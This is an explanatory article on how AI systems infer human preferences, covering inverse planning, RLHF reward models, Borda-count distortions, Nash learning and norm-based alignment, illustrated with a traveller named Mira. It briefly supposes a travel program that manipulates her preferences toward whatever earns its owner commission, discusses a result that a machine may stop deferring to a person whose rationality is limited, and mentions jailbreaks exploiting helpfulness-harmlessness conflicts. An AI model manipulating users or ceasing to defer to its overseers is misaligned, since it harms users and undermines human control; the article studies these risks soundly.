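The researchers started with a range of possible preferences, beliefs and levels of impatience, then worked out how likely each combination was, given the walker's route. In one test, a walker went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. If the model leaves out impatience, these choices imply that she prefers doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

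Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's judgements. They had 120 people rate explanations of the first two walks, knowing that the walkers had accurate beliefs and had previously favoured the café. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's top three explanations matched theirs for both walks. In the test with three lunches, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café.

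That last result is barely more than half, so it shows little except that many people don't simply count visits. The experiments also had no real walkers whose preferences the researchers could check, so they tested only whether the model interprets people as other people do. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that we share normative assumptions, copying those assumptions may be a good way to start, but a machine that does so will also copy our misunderstandings.

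### Learning the planner from data

Any list of biases may leave out the one that explains a person's behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If we attribute this to impatience, we might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, when she actually underestimated the work. The researchers therefore tried to use a neural network to learn the planner, the process that turns a person's preferences into actions.

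One group of researchers avoided the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either her rewards are known in some of those tasks or her planning is close to optimal. When some rewards were known, they trained a neural network to model her planning on those tasks, then used it to infer her rewards in the others. When they assumed near-optimal planning instead, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit her behaviour.

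They tested both methods on simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned optimally, while others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind came in two versions, with and without random noise in its choices. To score a method, the researchers planned optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the possible true reward this earned. Averaging their results for the six kinds of people gives:

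| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume noisy rationality, with a neural network | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Assume optimal planning, with a neural network | 87% | 47% | 67% |
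| Assume rational planning, calculated exactly | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which can only approximate good planning. For people who were optimal, exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned 86% to 89%. The averages suggest that their conclusion holds for people without noise, but exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

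The method that learned everything from scratch inferred almost worthless rewards, as the impossibility result would lead us to expect. Yet when the researchers moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted an optimal person's next move, this method did best, with 72% correct. Exact calculation got only 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good. When we study real people, we usually choose a method by its predictions. Doing so here would have meant choosing one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Christiano describes this problem, and this setting is simple enough to measure it.

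These experiments were all simulated, with thousands of demonstrations for each method. Real people probably also use different shortcuts in different tasks, which would weaken the assumption that they always plan the same way.

### When the person is still learning

These methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while we watch. Someone who is new to films may try several genres before she finds she likes thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can infer about such a learner. The learner sees the reward from each choice, while the observer sees only the choices.

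A "no-regret" learner is someone whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total reward she has lost compared with taking the best option every time. Without assuming anything else about her, an observer can do nearly as well as she does by guessing that whatever she took last time is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret over 100 holidays is at most 10, a friend who always books her previous trip has a regret of at most 11.

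The observer can't learn much else. Suppose a traveller always takes the Alps. She may value the Alps at 1 and the other two trips at 0, or she may value all three at one-third. She has no regret in either case, so both fit her behaviour, and any estimate of her rewards must be far off in at least one case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of inference can avoid this problem, however long we watch. This matters when the Alps are full, because the observer can't tell whether she would mind going to the beach instead.

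An observer can do better if the learner makes informative mistakes. The second kind of learner is noisily rational about her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the true rewards over time. The observer counts how often she has taken each option and works backwards:

R(x) − R(y) = (1/β) × ln(share of x / share of y).

If a traveller has chosen the Alps 60% of the time, the beach 30% and the city 10%, and β is 1, the Alps are worth about 0.69 more to her than the beach, and the beach about 1.10 more than the city. Her early choices distort these figures, but the distortion shrinks as she makes more choices. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. This guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it is weaker when she chooses some options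 very rarely.

The observer has to know β. If β is 2, the gaps are half as large. If it were −1, the same shares would mean that her preferences are reversed, with the city her favourite and the Alps her least favourite. The model rules this out by assuming that β is never negative.

These are mathematical results, without tests on people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that noisy rationality is a poor model of limited minds, since a person who fit it exactly would have to know the exact value of every option. They also leave open whether an observer can predict such a learner's eventual choice probabilities equally well.

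Both models assume that the rewards are fixed before the person starts learning. This fits Plott's idea that people discover preferences they already had. If people instead construct their preferences as they go, a traveller who tries the beach first may come to love beaches, when she might have come to love mountains had she started in the Alps. Her choices would settle either way, and an observer who saw only one history would conclude that she had wanted that kind of trip all along.

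## What do AI systems learn from inconsistent human comparisons?

An AI system that learns only by watching people has to infer which of their actions were mistakes. Companies that build chatbots also show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. These comparisons remove some of the guesswork, but they can conflict, and the standard training method still turns them into a single ranking of answers.

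### From comparisons to scores

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a huge collection of documents, then on examples of good answers, and then on people's comparisons of answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologising, giving a reason and promising a new date. The other suggests telling the professor that he'll have to deal with it. An annotator, the person who judges the answers, picks the first. Developers collect judgements like this because people are much better at recognising a good answer than at writing down rules for one (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice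 Perspectives*).

The developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer x a score r(x). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the formula for noisily rational choice to two answers, with β set to 1. The chance that an annotator prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, it is 88%. Training sets the scores to make the annotators' actual judgements as likely as possible. The developers then adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

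Scores can't form a cycle, so a reward model always produces an ordering. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, so it can't represent cycles either.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out when the assumption holds exactly. We must be able to assign each option x a positive number h(x) such that the odds of preferring x to y are h(x)/h(y). Multiplying the odds around any loop of options then gives 1, because these numbers cancel.

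Even a perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model doesn't show that anyone has an ordering of the answers. Suppose a developer takes the "better" answers from a strong language model and the "worse" answers from a weak one, and pairs them at random without anyone comparing them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data always fit Bradley–Terry. An answer's score then measures how much more often the strong model produces it than the weak one.

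### One ranking from Mira's three moods

Suppose a travel program asks Mira to compare the Alps (A), the beach (B) and the city (C) many times, with each pair coming up equally often. As before, her ordering is A-B-C 40% of the time, C-A-B 30% and B-C-A 30%, and the program doesn't know her mood. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for the Alps, 0 for the beach and −0.13 for the city:

| Comparison | Her judgements | What the reward model predicts |
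|---|---|---|
| Alps over beach | 70% | 53% |
| beach over city | 70% | 53% |
| city over Alps | 60% | 43% |

The reward model ranks the trips A, B, C, although 60% of her judgements put the city above the Alps. No scores could have fitted her judgements well, because the odds of 7 to 3, 7 to 3 and 3 to 2 multiply to about 8, and a perfect fit would require them to multiply to 1.

The next stage of training can magnify these small differences. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the new probability of recommending a trip is proportional to

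(original probability) × e^(t × score),

where t measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If the program originally recommended each trip equally often and t is 10, it now recommends the Alps 75% of the time, the beach 20% and the city 5%.

The reward model ranks the Alps first because they win the largest share of their comparisons. They win 70% against the beach and 40% against the city, an average of 55%. The beach averages 50% and the city 45%. These averages determine the ranking because the best-fitting scores predict each trip's actual average, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. If the scores implied that the Alps win only half their comparisons on average, for example, raising the Alps' score slightly would fit the data better.

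Ranking options by their average success against the others is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that reward models rank options this way whenever the judgements depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a passing mood or a mistake. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any option any score. If the program recorded Mira's mood with each judgement, it could learn three consistent rankings instead of averaging them.

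### What the average depends on

The ranking can change even if Mira's preferences stay the same. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the closest Bradley–Terry fit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the program compares the Alps with the city more than twice as often as it compares each of the other pairs, the ranking reverses to C, B, A.

Duplicate options can also change the ranking. Suppose the program lists the city trip under two descriptions that Mira likes equally, and again compares every pair equally often. The beach usually beats the city and is now compared with it twice, so the beach's average rises to 57%. The Alps' average falls to 50%, which puts the beach first. Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem arises especially naturally with language models, because they can phrase the same answer in many ways.

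Some developers replace the judgements on each pair with the majority choice before training the reward model. Mira's three trips then tie, as they did when HodgeRank scored her yes-or-no choices.

Comparisons also leave out how much each judgement matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay. Suppose 80% of users each gain 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot leaves out the grant, and the other 20% each gain 10 if it mentions the grant. Mentioning it gives an average benefit of 2 units per user, compared with 0.8 for leaving it out, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. Collecting more comparisons would not change that share. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training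 on comparisons can produce a significantly worse model than was possible, even with unlimited judgements and no noise.

It isn't clear how often real training data contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that language models violated transitivity when judging long answers, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Developers use language models as judges, but these rates don't measure how often human annotators produce cycles. Even without a cycle, hidden context can distort a ranking, as the Pell Grant example shows.

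### Keeping the comparisons

We can keep a probability for each pair of answers instead of forcing the judgements into an ordering. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a preference model that takes two answers together and estimates how likely a person is to prefer the first. The method then searches for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time against any other policy's. This policy can choose its answers at random, as a good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses moves.

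For Mira's data, we need to find how often the program should recommend each trip. The Alps beat the beach 70 to 30, a margin of 40 points, and the beach beats the city by the same margin. The city beats the Alps by 20 points.

- For an opponent who always proposes the Alps to gain nothing, its 40-point margin over the beach must balance its 20-point loss to the city. The program must therefore recommend the city twice as often as the beach.
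- For an opponent who always proposes the beach to gain nothing, its 40-point loss to the Alps must balance its 40-point margin over the city. The program must therefore recommend the Alps and the city equally often.

The solution is to recommend the Alps 40% of the time, the beach 20% and the city 40%. The city, which the reward model ranked last, ties with the Alps for first. An opponent who always proposed the city would win 60% of the comparisons against a travel program that always recommended the Alps, but every opponent wins exactly half against this mixture.

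*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one option beats each of the others in a majority vote, the rule always chooses it, even if there is a cycle among the others. If Mira usually preferred a cruise to each of the other three trips, the program would always recommend the cruise. Listing the city twice doesn't change its total share, because the two descriptions split its 40%.

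Following the majority is not always clearly better than standard training. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so standard training favours red. Nash learning chooses blue, which three of the five people like best. But the other two like blue least, while nobody ranks red below second. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

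The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. The three who like blue can report blue, green, red instead, which cuts red's wins to four and makes blue the winner.

### What the mixture is good for

The 40/20/40 mixture guarantees that no fixed alternative would win most of Mira's comparisons against it. It doesn't guarantee her better holidays. If her mood when the program chooses is also her mood when she travels, we can compare the mixture with always choosing the Alps:

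| Policy | She gets her favourite trip | She gets her least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| always the Alps | 40% of the time | 30% of the time |
| 40% Alps, 20% beach, 40% city | 34% of the time | 34% of the time |

The mixture does worse on both counts. It also doesn't recommend each trip in proportion to how often it is her favourite. The city and the beach are each her favourite in 30% of moods, but the city gets 40% of the recommendations and the beach gets 20%.

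The case for the mixture is stronger when the percentages describe a crowd. If 60% of users prefer the city to the Alps, a policy that a majority would vote to replace has an obvious defect, but a single traveller has no majority to satisfy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) argues that we should instead read a preference probability as one decision maker's degree of belief about what she prefers. On that reading, 60% means she is unsure which option she prefers, so finding out more seems better than choosing at random.

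In practice, the policy doesn't reach the mixture exactly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that developers penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, as in standard training. The penalty leaves only one solution, but that solution depends partly on how the language model behaved before anyone compared its answers.

### When neither answer is better

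Most training data don't include "I can't say" as an answer. An annotator who finds one answer kinder and the other more honest, and doesn't know which matters more, still has to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose one today and the other tomorrow.

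A reward model can also turn such choices into preferences that nobody has. Suppose another traveller can't compare the Alps with the city and picks between them at random. A free breakfast doesn't help him decide, so he also picks at random between the city and the Alps with breakfast. But he takes the Alps with breakfast over the plain Alps 95% of the time. The average win rates are 72.5% for the Alps with breakfast, 50% for the city and 27.5% for the plain Alps, so the reward model ranks the city between the other two. It predicts that he will choose the Alps with breakfast over the city, and the city over the plain Alps, about 66% of the time each, although he makes both choices at random.

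*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proposes letting people give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. This would distinguish the traveller who can't decide from one who is indifferent. But people may also call options incomparable because the question is ambiguous or they know too little about the options. A developer who wants to learn about conflicting values would need to ask people why they chose that answer.

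### When impulses do the voting

Many systems learn from how long people use something, which can reflect impulse more than judgement. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a music service that plays whatever keeps people listening longest. A user wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. She uses considered judgement to decide whether to start listening, but how long she continues depends on her impulses.

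Suppose the listener stays for 30 minutes on average when the service plays the singer and 10 minutes when it plays calm music. If she accepts whatever comes on, the service gets the most listening time by playing the singer. To change this, she has to accept the singer less than a third of the time, so that recommending the singer yields less than the 10 minutes that calm music does. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now and benefits only later, through better recommendations.

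Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical time horizon can steer the service towards what they want. The service steers everyone else towards what holds their attention. Steering is harder when other people really do want the singer, because the service may at first mistake the user for one of them. But a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject a song, can greatly shorten the horizon.

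The model assumes that users are impatient but that their considered judgement is fully rational, and that the service already knows how each kind of user behaves. Real users may find the service harder to steer, which is a reason to build in the extra click instead of relying on them to train the service by refusing songs.

### When the system changes the preferences

Shirali's listener wants the same thing throughout a session. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this assumption often fails because AI systems help form the preferences they learn from. They describe preferences as having layers that can change at different speeds, from passing urges to practical goals, personal commitments and abstract values.

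Even collecting the data can change people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If a program makes the undecided traveller choose between the Alps and the city a hundred times, it may record a preference that it helped to create.

A reward model can't detect when a program is shaping the preferences of the person judging it. Suppose a travel program gradually teaches Mira to love whichever trip earns its owner the largest commission. She will later approve of its recommendations, so it will score highly. Kanwal and Tran would instead judge the program by how it changes her preferences over time. They want the changes to be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

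This framework is not yet a tested method, and its standards are hard to apply using judgments that the process itself may have shaped. If the program produced both Mira's love of the beach and her endorsement of that love, her endorsement is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable. We could compare her with similar travellers who used a different program, but we would still have to decide which changes were good for them.

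### Norms instead of preferences

Kanwal and Tran keep people's preferences at the centre of alignment but treat them as moving. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want a different target. They criticise a "preferentist" approach that combines four claims:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
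- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and we should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
- A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first claim, they argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for weighing those values. A reward function can therefore work for a narrow task in which people are willing to make trade-offs, but not for a person's values as a whole. Against the second claim, they argue that rational agents don't need to maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The third claim leaves it unclear what an AI system should do when someone's preferences change or conflict between contexts, as Mira's do.

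They object to the fourth claim partly because someone who judges which of two answers is less harmful is applying a particular norm, and may not prefer that answer all things considered. For example, in one part of the data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other, they chose the answer that avoided helping with harmful requests. A single reward model trained on both parts mixes the two standards and represents nobody's overall preference.

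Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A travel assistant might have to describe all the available trips, respect Mira's budget and refuse to sell her a series of ticket exchanges that leads back to the ticket she started with. None of these norms requires her to rank the trips consistently. A tutor or a medical assistant would have different norms, so developers wouldn't need one reward function that covers everything people value.

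The best-known case for keeping preferences as the target comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his view, a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Benavoli and colleagues set out these principles and adopt them for their analysis without endorsing them.

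One argument for this view is that norms don't settle every choice. A travel assistant that has been honest and stayed within budget still has to recommend something, and the Alps are a good recommendation for Mira largely because she would like them. Another argument is that people disagree about norms too. Halpern and colleagues point out that when developers train a system on a written list of principles, someone has already combined different people's views to write the list, and someone must decide what to do when the principles conflict. The people who define a good assistant can also use that role as an excuse for overriding the customer, if they think they know better than she does.

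Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people with different aims can often agree on rules for dealing with one another. That seems right for rules against deception or exploitation, but less so for contested moral questions. They can also count attention to the customer's wishes among the norms of a good assistant, which brings the two views closer. For someone like Mira, norms help most in deciding how to treat her when her preferences conflict, and much less in choosing between the Alps and the city.

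### Asking, abstaining and acting on agreement

When Mira's judgements don't settle the matter, a program could ask her, leave the decision open, or act only on the comparisons she always answers the same way.

Whether an assistant should ask a user before acting depends on how reliable her answer would be. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a trip is worth 2 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −2, and that not going is worth 0. If the assistant books without asking, the expected value is 0.4. If it asks and she always answers correctly, she accepts only when the trip is good, and the expected value rises to 1.2. If she answers wrongly 30% of the time, the expected value is 0.6. Once she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

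Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is fully rational, the machine always leaves her in control. If her rationality is limited, the machine must represent its uncertainty about what she wants, or it may stop deferring to her. Forcing a person to choose between options she can't compare can therefore do further damage, because it makes her look error-prone and gives the machine less reason to consult her.

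Preference learning also involves choosing which comparisons to ask people about. To find good candidates for more human judgements, Formenti and colleagues train several preference models on the same data and look for comparisons on which the models disagree. In small experiments with a simulated judge, this disagreement helped identify errors. But the models disagree mainly where they lack data. With enough of Mira's judgements, they would all predict that she prefers the city to the Alps 60% of the time, and comparing them would not reveal that anything was unresolved.

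Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for detecting this kind of conflict. It estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so an answer that is strongly favoured in some judgements and rejected in others gets a wide range. They used it on the data that mixed helpfulness with avoiding harm. Some attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers work by setting these two aims against each other. When they penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the model favoured the dangerous answers much less often.

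This kind of caution can favor some users over others. Information about the Pell Grant also divides users, so a chatbot that avoids divisive answers might leave it out, which would harm poorer students. When a system abstains from choosing between two options, showing people both is safer than showing them neither.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that people have different goals but all regard certain actions as unacceptable. They prove that a reward model trained on enough of these people's comparisons will score every safe course of action above every unsafe one. Where people disagree, the largest group can dominate. With three options, if more than two-thirds of the comparisons come from people with the same ordering, the reward model reproduces that ordering. In simulations where most users shared one goal and supplied ten times as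 much data as the others, the model preserved the shared judgements about safety but scored the majority's favourite behaviour too highly.

Lin and Brown therefore use the crowd's comparisons to learn a set of skills that each respect the shared limits, rather than adding this reward to the goals of a new task. They then train the system to combine the skills. This reduced unsafe behaviour in their simulations without an explicit definition of safety. The method works only if the people who supply the comparisons share the limits.

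For Mira, the three approaches lead to different recommendations:

| Approach | What the travel program does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | finds out what she wants before booking | her answer may depend on the question or on a passing mood |
| Abstain | shows her all three trips without ranking them | she gets no help with the choice |
| Act on agreement | never books a night at the airport, which she always ranks last | her moods disagree about every pair of trips |

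The program can combine them by ruling out the airport, asking her a question, and showing her all three trips if she doesn't answer. Asking her to compare the Alps and the city again would add only one judgement to a 60/40 split. But if the program asked about her mood, and the mood lasted until she travelled, it could book her favourite trip every time instead of 40% of the time.
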